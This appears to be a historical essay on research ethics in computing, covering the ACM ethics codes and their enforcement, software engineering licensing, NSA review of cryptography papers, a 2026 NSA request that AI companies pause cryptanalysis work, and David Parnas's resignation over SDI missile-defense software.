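The 2018 wording is more realistic. Read literally, the 1992 rule would have barred ACM members from most weapons work, which was a large part of the field. But the new wording lets the people building a system judge whether its harm is justified, without having to persuade anyone else.

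According to an account of the drafting in Communications of the ACM, the writers deliberately softened the language, replacing the categorical "moral imperatives" of 1992 with "ethical principles", because they meant the code as aspirational guidance for a broad community. They also extended the principles to computing professionals outside ACM. Only ACM members and, under the bylaws, members of its special interest groups and winners of its awards have to commit themselves to the code.

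The 2018 code is more demanding than its predecessor in some respects. It calls for "extraordinary care" over risks in machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* reports that where no suitable standards of care exist, professionals must see that someone develops them. Researchers could reasonably read that last duty as an instruction to do what the biologists did in 1975.

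Still, the code suits people who build and run systems better than people who publish methods. None of the headings of its 25 principles mentions research or publication. A professor who releases a new technique for imitating voices might argue, with some justification, that the principle on deployment applies to whoever puts it to use.

### Complaints and penalties

A society can also use a code to discipline its members. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, who helped write the 1992 code, explain that professional associations traditionally used codes to persuade the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. To do this, the associations needed a way to deter bad conduct, so they usually combined a code with an ethics review board.

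ACM moved away from that model in 1992. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, ACM replaced specific rules with more general guidance because the profession was developing so quickly. The new code described adherence as "largely a voluntary matter", and the only penalty it mentioned was loss of membership for gross misconduct.

Guidance of this kind depends on people learning it, and universities did little to help. In the years before the 1992 code, *Computing, research, and war* described the University of California, Irvine, as the only US computer science department with an active research program on the social implications of computing. Academics who pursued these questions elsewhere had trouble finding jobs and getting promoted.

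By 2022, ACM had adopted a fuller enforcement procedure. A complaint against a group that trained a model to identify strangers from photographs, for example, would have to identify the principle the group broke and would normally have to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of ACM's ethics committee can accept a late complaint, but the limit suits a dispute between colleagues better than the misuse of research, which may take years to appear.

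The chair can also decline the case. If it goes ahead, ACM staff or committee members interview both sides and report back, normally within six months. A chair who finds a violation can recommend a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences, suspension or expulsion, among other measures. The researchers can contest this before the Council, which must decide whether a violation more likely than not occurred. Three-fourths of all Council members must agree before any penalty takes effect, and the researchers can then appeal to ACM's president.

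For an academic, the most serious penalty on the list is a ban on publishing in some or all ACM publications. ACM runs many of the field's important conferences, so in areas such as human–computer interaction a ban could damage a career. It would affect the photograph group less, because they could still publish at NeurIPS or ICLR, which ACM does not run.

ACM keeps the proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can. It may tell its members the result of a Council vote but does not have to. Confidentiality protects people from false accusations, but it also weakens deterrence, since researchers who never hear of a penalty have little reason to take one into account. Outsiders can't tell whether ACM has ever punished anyone for the uses of their work, or how often.

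### Licensing software engineers

Losing a legal license to practice would have been a much heavier penalty than expulsion from a society. U.S. states license professional engineers, and in June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers added software engineering to the disciplines it would license. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, was skeptical of licensing but reported that supporters expected it to substantially improve both the education of software professionals and the practice of software development. In *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?*, John Speed explained for the Texas board that only licensed engineers could offer engineering services or use an engineering title without restriction.

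ACM was already working with the IEEE Computer Society to define software engineering as a profession. Their joint projects included a code of ethics, a recommended curriculum and a "body of knowledge" that practitioners should master. Texas asked the two societies to help set criteria for its licensing examinations. ACM appointed an advisory panel in March 1999, and in May its Council voted to oppose licensing as premature and ineffective. According to an official account in Communications of the ACM, the Council withdrew ACM from the joint committee in June 2000 because it judged that the committee had become too closely tied to licensing.

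Representatives of the Texas board had told the panel that they wanted to license software engineers "to assure the public safety". The Council's main argument, published in Communications of the ACM as *Not Now, Not Like This*, was that nobody knew how to write a test that would do so. A structural engineer who signs a building design can check it against a building code, but software had no equivalent. A license would therefore give the public a false assurance.

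The other objections concerned the Texas scheme itself. To get a license, a software engineer would have to pass the general examinations for professional engineers, which covered subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The scheme also applied only to consultants, leaving out the employees of companies that made safety-critical systems. Some Council members suspected that the engineering bodies, which depended on license fees, saw programmers as a source of growth. In Canada, two of these bodies had sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for starting a software engineering program outside its college of engineering.

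ACM's panel was split. Some members thought licensing was inevitable and wanted ACM to help do it well. Others hoped that starting early would push the field to mature. The Council decided that the possible harm outweighed any possible good.

The biologists' experience partly supports the dissenters. NIH did not know in 1976 how dangerous recombinant DNA was, but it set containment levels anyway and relaxed them as evidence came in. ACM treated a similar lack of knowledge as a reason to wait. But a sealed cabinet keeps bacteria in whether or not anyone knows how harmful they are, whereas an examination in thermodynamics would not have made a program any safer. The Council was probably right about that examination. Its commitment to research and to identifying standards of practice was sensible, but it carried no penalty for anyone who ignored the results.

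Licensing went ahead without ACM. The national council that writes US engineering examinations introduced one in software engineering in 2013 but discontinued it after April 2019 because so few people had taken it. Most software jobs did not require a license, so engineers had little reason to take the exam.

Even a successful licensing scheme might have had little effect on academic research. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, states usually require a license of people who offer engineering services directly to the public or who design structures such as roads. For a design, only the person who authorizes it needs a license, however many others worked on it. A professor who publishes an algorithm does neither, so any revival of the idea, such as a 2025 proposal to license AI engineers, would have to define the licensed activity much more broadly to cover university laboratories.

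### Does reading the code change decisions?

Without licenses, and with few visible penalties, the code has to work mainly by persuasion. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it works, using 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

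Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and then faced 11 short dilemmas. Most came from questions that programmers had posted online or from an earlier study of business students. Topics included collecting user data, being honest with customers and reporting problems. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during inspections. For each, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

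The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told one group that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. The groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the dilemma about user data, 52% of the students who saw the code chose a particular option, against 35% of those who did not. Among professionals the figures were 59% and 46%. With 11 dilemmas, some gaps of this size will appear by chance, but the study could also have missed a real effect that large. Other dilemmas left little room for improvement. Only one of the 63 students said they would take company code home on a personal drive.

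The comparison was also narrower than the headline result suggests. The control group had been told that the company valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the ACM code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Participants answered a questionnaire about what they would do, with no penalty for any answer. The experiment could not show the effect of studying a code for years or seeing a colleague lose a job for breaking it, and it did not test researchers deciding whether to publish. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, while others found no effect.

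Only 39 of the 105 professionals (37%) had both heard of ACM before the study and known that it had a code of ethics. The proportion among students was almost the same.

McNamara and colleagues did find one difference, between students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognized any real events and students who did not. None of the 19 who mentioned it would have built the test-evading software, while the others were significantly more willing to. Students who follow such stories may already care more about ethics, so the result does not prove that hearing about a scandal changes behavior. But the software Volkswagen's engineers built cost the company billions of dollars, and that may be easier to remember than a list of principles.

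## Cryptographers and government review of their papers

ACM's codes left members to decide what counted as harm. In the late 1970s, academic cryptographers, who study how to make and break secret codes, faced a much more specific demand. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, wanted to see their papers before publication and hold some back. The two sides settled on voluntary prepublication review, in which authors could send a paper to an outside body that might ask for changes or secrecy.

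### Public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand, by courier or some other safe route. In the mid-1970s Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford looked for a way to avoid this step and to prove who had sent an electronic message. In the system they proposed, each person has two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT then devised a practical version, RSA. Public-key cryptography now lets two parties who have never communicated before set up a private channel over the internet, as LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp (2025) explain in *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition*.

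Until then, the NSA had largely had American cryptography to itself. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a history for the National Academies, describes the agency's fears that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn something that helped them read American ones. A single paper could also shorten the life of a great deal of code equipment, which stays in service for decades. Some American machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last through 2030. But businesses increasingly needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, and Wallerstein acknowledged that too much secrecy could also harm national security.

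### The Meyer letter and the Davida secrecy order

In 1977 IEEE scheduled a symposium with several papers on new cryptographic methods. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, sent a letter warning that presenting them might expose the authors and IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The law treated cryptography with defense uses as a munition, and foreigners would be in the audience. Under the government's export rules, sharing technical data with foreigners could count as exporting it, even at an open meeting inside the United States, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Meyer gave only his home address in the letter, but he turned out to work for the NSA.

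On legal advice, the MIT researchers stopped distributing their paper, according to a policy study by ACM (1994). IEEE went ahead with the symposium. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action, and the NSA disowned the letter. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, pointed to a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Meyer's private letter had still delayed an important paper for a while.

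The next intervention was official. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, an associate professor there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, imposed a secrecy order. If Davida disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not tell him the reason for the order, how long it would last or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who planned to sell an inexpensive voice scrambler also received a secrecy order.

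The orders were binding, but Davida and his chancellor protested, and newspapers covered both cases. The publicity led the government to lift Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

### Inman's appeal and the dispute over grants

Inman made the NSA's case publicly in a 1979 speech to the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association. He warned that open publication of cryptography research was harming national security, and said the NSA would seek legal authority to limit publication unless the two sides found a satisfactory solution.

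The NSA also had some influence over research money. Under a 1977 understanding, the National Science Foundation (NSF) sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment but remained free to fund them over its objections. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had concluded that open publication of the likely results would seriously damage national security, and it suggested that the two researchers discuss funding with the agency directly. Adleman feared that NSA funding would bring review before publication, which could lead to classification.

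The dispute reached the front page of The New York Times. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau compared it with what physicists had experienced at Los Alamos and biologists under the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA. She wrote that mathematicians had been free from restraint until then.

After talks at the White House, NSF and the NSA both agreed to fund cryptography. NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 on the condition that he report any result that might require classification and wait up to sixty days to publish it while officials decided. MIT objected to this language in Rivest's grant. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and NSF negotiated new wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

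These grant conditions were the closest the dispute came to the method NIH had used with biologists, because researchers had to accept them to get the money. But NSF told grantees that it expected basic research to be classified only "in very rare instances", and the conditions did not apply to cryptographers with other funding.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. Their task was to meet the agency's concerns without unduly hampering research or infringing free speech.

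The members first considered a compulsory system, in which the NSA would define cryptography and every author in the field would have to submit papers to the agency. They rejected this, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None had sought a security clearance, so they had accepted the need for some restriction only as a working hypothesis. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The legal basis for compulsion was also doubtful. A June 1981 study from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, left open whether the government had statutory authority for such controls and whether the Constitution allowed them.

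Communications of the ACM printed the group's recommendations that July, as *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981). The group proposed a trial, which ACM's 1994 study describes as a two-year experiment. It worked as follows:

1. The NSA, after consulting the technical societies, decided which research areas to cover and invited authors to send in their manuscripts.
2. An author who agreed sent the paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
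3. The NSA returned it promptly, explaining any proposed change, deletion or delay as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal then decided for themselves, because neither had to accept a restriction even if the committee supported it.

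An author who refused therefore faced no penalty under the scheme. The NSA could still have tried to use export law, or asked for a secrecy order if the author had applied for a patent, but both approaches had already caused it trouble.

Davida was the only member of the group to reject the proposal. In a minority report, he argued against any restraints. He pointed out that it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also argued that a voluntary system might be a first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA could use the group's report as evidence that government controls were necessary.

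RSA illustrates Davida's first point, since it was both a mathematical result and the basis of a commercial product. His second fear was reasonable in 1981, because Inman had already threatened to seek legislation. But that threat also gave the majority a reason to compromise, as the prospect of outside regulation had for the biologists at Asilomar.

### How authors used the system and why it faded

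By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It judged that two had implications for national security, and everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome of both. The agency still worried that the arrangement would set a precedent, and that reviewing a paper for security and publication at the same time was risky. It most feared a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might get through the scheme and do serious damage.

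The two-year trial was still running in 1994. According to ACM, the NSA had made few requests, though some authors had agreed not to publish and others had made minor changes. The agency had also helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application involving Shamir, who thanked it publicly. ACM found no lasting chilling effect on research. MDWiki's *George Davida*, however, cites a 1989 New York Times story about a paper on codes that was distributed despite government objections. Davida told the newspaper that the NSA had "bullied the academic community".

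No one seems to have abolished the scheme, but it mattered less as the field grew. In 1982 the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Wallerstein warned that these conditions would be hard to find in other sciences, and they soon disappeared in cryptography itself. By 1991 Apple, AT&T, IBM and Microsoft had all bought RSA's digital-signature technology, and strong encryption was available worldwide, so a voluntary American review could not reverse its spread.

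Congress also limited the NSA's role through the Computer Security Act of 1987, which had a civilian agency set security standards for the government's unclassified computers, with the NSA as an adviser. The main dispute moved from research papers to products. In 1993 the White House proposed Clipper, a telephone encryption chip with a secret cipher and a spare key that the government would hold for authorized wiretaps. Public comments were overwhelmingly negative.

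### Openness as the responsible course

Many cryptographers concluded that openness was the responsible course. Users cannot tell whether a cipher is safe by looking at it. The best evidence is that many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and they can only try if they know how it works. In 1975 the government proposed a Data Encryption Standard based on an IBM design, which the NSA had changed in ways including shortening the key. Critics feared that the key was too short and that the agency had hidden a trapdoor in the design. Researchers could examine the algorithm, and for about nineteen years nobody found a serious threat to it other than trying every possible key. Clipper's cipher was secret, so experts lacked this kind of evidence that it was safe.

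The argument still has supporters. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed AI systems that could publicly search for weaknesses. His reason was that engineers were choosing new ciphers at the time, and in the best case the search would justify confidence in those ciphers.

The case for openness is strong in cryptography because publication helps people choose better ciphers. It is weaker if a system is already in use and its owners need months or years to replace it. Researchers who find flaws in software often address this by warning the maker before they publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Openness also suited academics, who needed publications for their careers. It gave them a rule about sharing results but no guidance on which problems to study.

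### Rogaway's challenge

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, discussed that choice in a lecture to his colleagues in December 2015. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked documents revealing mass surveillance of communications. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) called cryptographers' inability to resist this surveillance a failure of their field. Rogaway thought most of his colleagues did not feel that the leaks implicated them at all.

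Rogaway's central claim was that "cryptography rearranges power", because it affects who can read, hide or prove what. Cryptographers therefore influence politics even if they see their work as mathematical puzzles. He argued that they had a duty to promote the social good as well as avoid doing harm themselves. Scientists had endorsed this "ethic of responsibility" since the Second World War, but few had taken it to heart. He blamed technological optimism in particular, because researchers who assume that technology makes life better can treat good technical work as their whole contribution to society.

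Rogaway compared two papers from the early 1980s to argue that academics had stripped politics out of the field. In one, David Chaum proposed a way to hide who was emailing whom. In the other, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali put encryption on a more rigorous mathematical footing. Other researchers cited the two papers about equally often, roughly 4,500 and 3,800 times. But the ten most-cited papers that built on one had no conference or journal in common with the ten that built on the other. Work that followed Goldwasser and Micali appeared at the leading cryptography and theory conferences, while work that followed Chaum mostly appeared elsewhere. Rogaway rejected the explanation that Chaum's problem was unsuited to rigorous mathematics, because researchers did treat it rigorously more than twenty years later.

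Two papers are a small sample, and anonymous email also raises engineering problems that could lead researchers to other conferences. Rogaway's other evidence was largely personal. In nearly twenty years of advising undergraduates, he had almost never seen a student consider the social worth of a job. A faculty candidate had told him, "I am a body without a soul." These observations make his account plausible but don't show how common the attitude was.

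His remedy was also very different from the NSA's. He wanted cryptographers to work on protecting ordinary people from surveillance, but he did not propose stopping those who disagreed from working on something else.

### The NSA's request to AI companies

The NSA returned to the question in 2026, this time with companies whose AI models were finding new results in cryptography. That July, Anthropic had published some findings that did not affect any system in use, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Other findings stayed private. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

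The administration asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a December 3 New York Times report that the NSA had made the request to those two companies weeks earlier, and had asked them to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied, but two unnamed people told Reuters that all three had, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of them said Anthropic had paused in October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November.

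On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to withstand future quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not mention a pause.

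They did cite Goldwasser, now a professor at MIT, who had argued the day before that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and thought it essential to disclose dangerous findings carefully, so that people had time to respond. But she distinguished careful disclosure from slowing discovery itself. She argued that cryptography owed its strength to decades of open scrutiny, and that no one could assume mathematical results would stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument was familiar to cryptographers long before 2026.

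Her distinction would settle the matter if companies could reliably keep their findings secret. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and a stolen discovery might do harm even if nobody published it. A pause reduces that risk but loses time. A Reuters source said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expected restrictions to fail because foreign companies would do the research themselves.

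### Who could refuse

In 1981 the NSA asked individual authors to show it their finished papers. They could refuse, and the research continued either way. In 2026 the NSA asked companies to stop the research. A few executives could agree on behalf of all their employees, and a cryptographer who objected could resign but could not take the model. The pause was therefore binding on such an employee, while the earlier review had been voluntary for professors.

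It is less clear whether the companies themselves could have refused. No one has reported a legal order or a threat. But VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model has a strong reason to agree. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly accepted that decisions about code-breaking research belonged to the government, calling encryption "a little bit of special case".

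In the 1970s the NSA mainly feared the spread of strong encryption, which was good for the public's privacy. In 2026 it was urging a faster move to stronger encryption, and the companies agreed that their findings could help attackers in the meantime. That is a better reason for temporary secrecy than the agency had in 1977. But the NSA's job also includes breaking codes. According to Geo News, one rule it is considering would require that it see any significant code-breaking result first, so it could learn of a weakness before the people whose messages were exposed.

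The 1981 study group published its procedure and gave authors a way to appeal. The public learned of the 2026 request from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not determine whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules might include security clearances for sensitive work, and one source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it. None of these accounts mentions a request to university cryptographers, who remain free to publish but do not have the companies' unreleased models.

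## David Parnas's resignation over missile defense software

Some computer scientists objected to military work by refusing to do it. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had studied the aiming of antiaircraft guns during the Second World War, declined to send a wartime paper to an engineer working on guided missiles. In his letter, which The Atlantic Monthly printed in January 1947, he said he did not expect to publish any more work that militarists might misuse. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made a broader case in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He argued that computers should not do certain jobs, such as a judge's or a psychotherapist's, even if they could, and that researchers could choose to leave such projects alone. Both men had secure positions but could not make their colleagues follow them.

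The best-known refusal in computing came nine years later from David Parnas, who had worked on weapons for years and had no general objection to them.

### The panel on battle management

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His administration turned the idea into a research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly known as Star Wars. Under the plan, satellites would spot Soviet missiles soon after launch, and weapons in orbit and on the ground would shoot down the missiles and any warheads that got through.

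Computers would have to run the battle, and Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, listed what their software would have to do: warn of an attack, calculate each missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to the targets, aim those weapons, and check what they had hit.

The Pentagon's SDI office set up a panel to identify the computing problems that stood in the way of missile defense. The office paid the panel's nine members $1,000 a day, according to Mohr's New York Times report, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas received his invitation in May 1985, as he recalled in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988). He was a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, an American citizen with a secret clearance, and a leading researcher in software engineering. He had also helped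 develop the weapons software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft.

After the panel's first meeting, Parnas spent two weeks writing down the problems and concluded that nobody would solve them. He resigned on June 28, 1985, and sent the SDI office eight short essays explaining why. No scientist hired by the office was known to have quit before, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' "Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel." *American Scientist* published the essays in full, and *Communications of the ACM* reprinted them that December.

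### Why nobody could trust the software

Parnas started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge under a slightly heavier load bends slightly more. Engineers describe this with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so they can learn a good deal about the loads in between from a few tests. A program can handle one input correctly and do something completely different with the next, so passing a test is weak evidence about untested cases.

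Testers can try every case only when there are few cases. A program that depends on 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2<sup>40</sup> possible states, or about a trillion. A machine that checked a million states a second would finish in about 13 days. With 80 conditions it would need about 38 billion years, and large programs have far more than 80. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but designers build chips from many copies of a few small circuits and can test each kind of circuit completely. Software rarely has such repetition. Parnas thought this difference was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

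Missile defense made the problem worse because the programmers would not know what the system would face. Software that aims weapons has to rely on assumptions about its targets, such as how they move and how to separate their signals from noise. The Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys, perhaps on the day of the attack. It could also destroy some of the satellites and jam the links between them, so no one could predict which parts of the system would still work.

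Engineers build programs that keep running when parts fail. Parnas had seen this work only when past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack. An enemy would cause many failures at once, and a late calculation could let a warhead through.

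The usual answer to such doubts is a realistic test, but for the SDI that would have required a nuclear war. Even a small change to a military aircraft's software required extensive trials on the ground and then in flight, under conditions close to battle, and errors still appeared in combat.

Programmers also depend on fixing software while people use it. Parnas described the Navy flying programmers to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covering the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile attack might last only half an hour, too short a time to find an error, correct it and try again.

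Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident the program would work, though he did not claim to have proved that it would fail. Reagan's promise made this a serious objection. As Parnas (1986) pointed out in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, the United States could give up the threat of nuclear retaliation only if it trusted its defenses.

### The remedies he rejected

Better working methods were the most obvious remedy, and Parnas had spent years developing them. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to show what academic methods could do by rewriting the software of a working aircraft. The project was supposed to take two to four years but was still going in 1985. Its methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and they worked best when the designers had already built something similar, but nobody had built anything like the SDI. "I am not a modest man," Parnas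 wrote, but he admitted that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and he did not expect another 20 years of research to change that.

The SDI office had higher hopes for artificial intelligence. One of its officers, Major Simon Worden, said that human programmers could not write the software, so AI would have to write and debug it. Parnas replied that "AI" had two meanings. One was any program that solved a problem that had previously required human intelligence. He admired some of this work, but each success depended on close study of one problem and offered no general technique for solving others.

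The other meaning was rule-based programming, in which developers asked experts for their rules of thumb and put them into a program. When the program failed, they added another rule. Parnas thought this produced software that was even harder to predict than ordinary programs. There was also no expert to ask, because nobody could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. His criticism fitted the AI of 1985 better than modern systems, which learn from examples rather than from an expert's rules. But those examples need to be realistic, and nobody has data from an all-out missile attack.

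Another proposal was automatic programming, in which a computer would write the program from a description of what people wanted. Parnas observed that people had used this phrase since the 1940s for whatever programming language came next. It originally referred to a system that punched the right holes in a paper tape. Newer languages did reduce errors, but someone still had to describe correctly what the program should do, and nobody had the information to do that for the SDI.

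The same gap undermined mathematical proofs of correctness. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it should do, but not that the specification is right. Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks, and he knew of no way to prove that a program would survive unknown damage to its hardware. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof for a much larger program, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. But that team knew what its program had to do, while the SDI's programmers would have had to guess how the enemy would behave.

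### The replies

Commander James Offutt, the SDI official to whom Parnas addressed his letter, conceded it was "probably true" that existing techniques would not produce reliable programs, but he told Mohr that the panel's job was to look for new ones. He was convinced that computer simulations of an attack would provide a realistic test. Simulations would have found many errors, but they could include only the decoys and tactics their designers had imagined.

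Others thought Parnas had judged too early. "I'm not convinced that it's either feasible or infeasible," said Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at Caltech who stayed on the panel. Another member, Richard Lipton of Princeton, asked how critics could call a design impossible before the panel had proposed one. This objection was fair about the details, but Parnas had relied mainly on two features that any design would share: an enemy who could change tactics and the lack of a full rehearsal.

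John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, attacked the critics' authority. He wrote in his draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) that no principle of computer science ruled out 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code. He suspected colleagues of exaggerating their technical knowledge to support a political cause. He cited AT&T's electronic telephone switching software, which he put at close to 50 million lines, as a counterexample. He added in his notes *Computing for SDI* (1985) that the software had worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested the whole system end to end.

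McCarthy repeated part of this argument on an electronic bulletin board, and the moderator of an early online discussion of computer failures circulated the exchange (Neumann (1985), in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*). In it, McCarthy admitted that he did not know the software engineering literature. Parnas answered that McCarthy was criticizing essays he had not read. He said he had never claimed that a given program could not be written and debugged. He was defending "a much weaker and safer position", that no one could know with confidence that the program met its specification or that the specification was right.

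McCarthy was correct that computer science had no theorem ruling out large, reliable programs, but Parnas's argument did not depend on one. The telephone example also gives Parnas some support, because telephone companies could correct the software after they installed it, and a dropped call was not a disaster. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, later found that the long-distance telephone system had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification.

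Martin Moore, a programmer who contributed to Neumann's forum, had a better counterexample. He had written most of the central software for a system at Cape Canaveral that could destroy a rocket if it veered toward a populated area. Engineers could not fully test the system without blowing up a rocket, yet he considered the risk of failure acceptably low. His case shows that full testing is not always necessary. But his system had one main task and dealt with American rockets whose designers were trying to help it succeed.

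### What the panel concluded

The remaining members finished their work without Parnas. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that technologies the country "could" develop in the next several years would put the hardware and software within reach. Despite this optimism, the panel accepted much of the criticism. It agreed that software on this scale would always contain errors, that no single technique would be a "magic bullet", and that nobody could run a full-scale test short of war. It also judged most of the designs under discussion infeasible because they needed excessively complex software that no one could test adequately.

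The panel wanted to change the whole system's design. Military contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and assumed they could add the software cheaply at the end. The panel proposed letting groups of satellites fight largely on their own. Close coordination, for instance to stop two satellites from shooting at the same missile, would improve performance by only about 20% in some cases, and it caused many of the reliability and testing problems.

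Loosely connected parts would be easier to test because engineers could infer the performance of the whole from a sample. The panel compared this with testing nuclear missiles. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect a similar hit rate in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's.

This was the most substantial reply Parnas received, because it directly addressed size and complexity. Its weak point is the assumption of independence. Satellites that run the same program share its errors, and a decoy that fools one may fool all of them. Sixteen hits in 20 tests are good evidence about a missile aimed at a fixed target, but much weaker evidence about a defense against an opponent who has studied the tests.

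The two sides also had different goals. Parnas was judging whether the system could fulfill Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The panel did not expect early versions to provide a "near-perfect" defense, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel in August 1985, heard someone suggest that the system did not have to work so long as it was a credible deterrent. By that standard, fairly unreliable software might be good enough. But the public had heard Reagan's promise, and Parnas thought scientists should tell the president and the public that it could not be achieved.

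### A professional duty

Parnas presented his resignation as a matter of professional responsibility. He wrote in the letter that scientists had a duty to tell the president "we have no technological magic that will accomplish that". He stressed that he did not object to weapons development in general and that his conclusions did not depend on politics.

His politics did become more critical. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview with a Canadian peace magazine, Parnas (1987) called SDI technology dangerous because it would provoke the development of more nuclear weapons. He said he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country and wanted no more contracts with the US military. Still, he was not a pacifist. He approved of precise weapons that spared civilians, admired countries such as Switzerland whose forces threatened only invaders, and would not rule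 out working on weapons again.

Parnas held that professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore ethical questions, and must make sure they are solving the real problem. The last obligation explains why he felt he had to resign. He could have accepted the fee and recommended worthwhile research, but he believed the country would never get the shield it was paying for.

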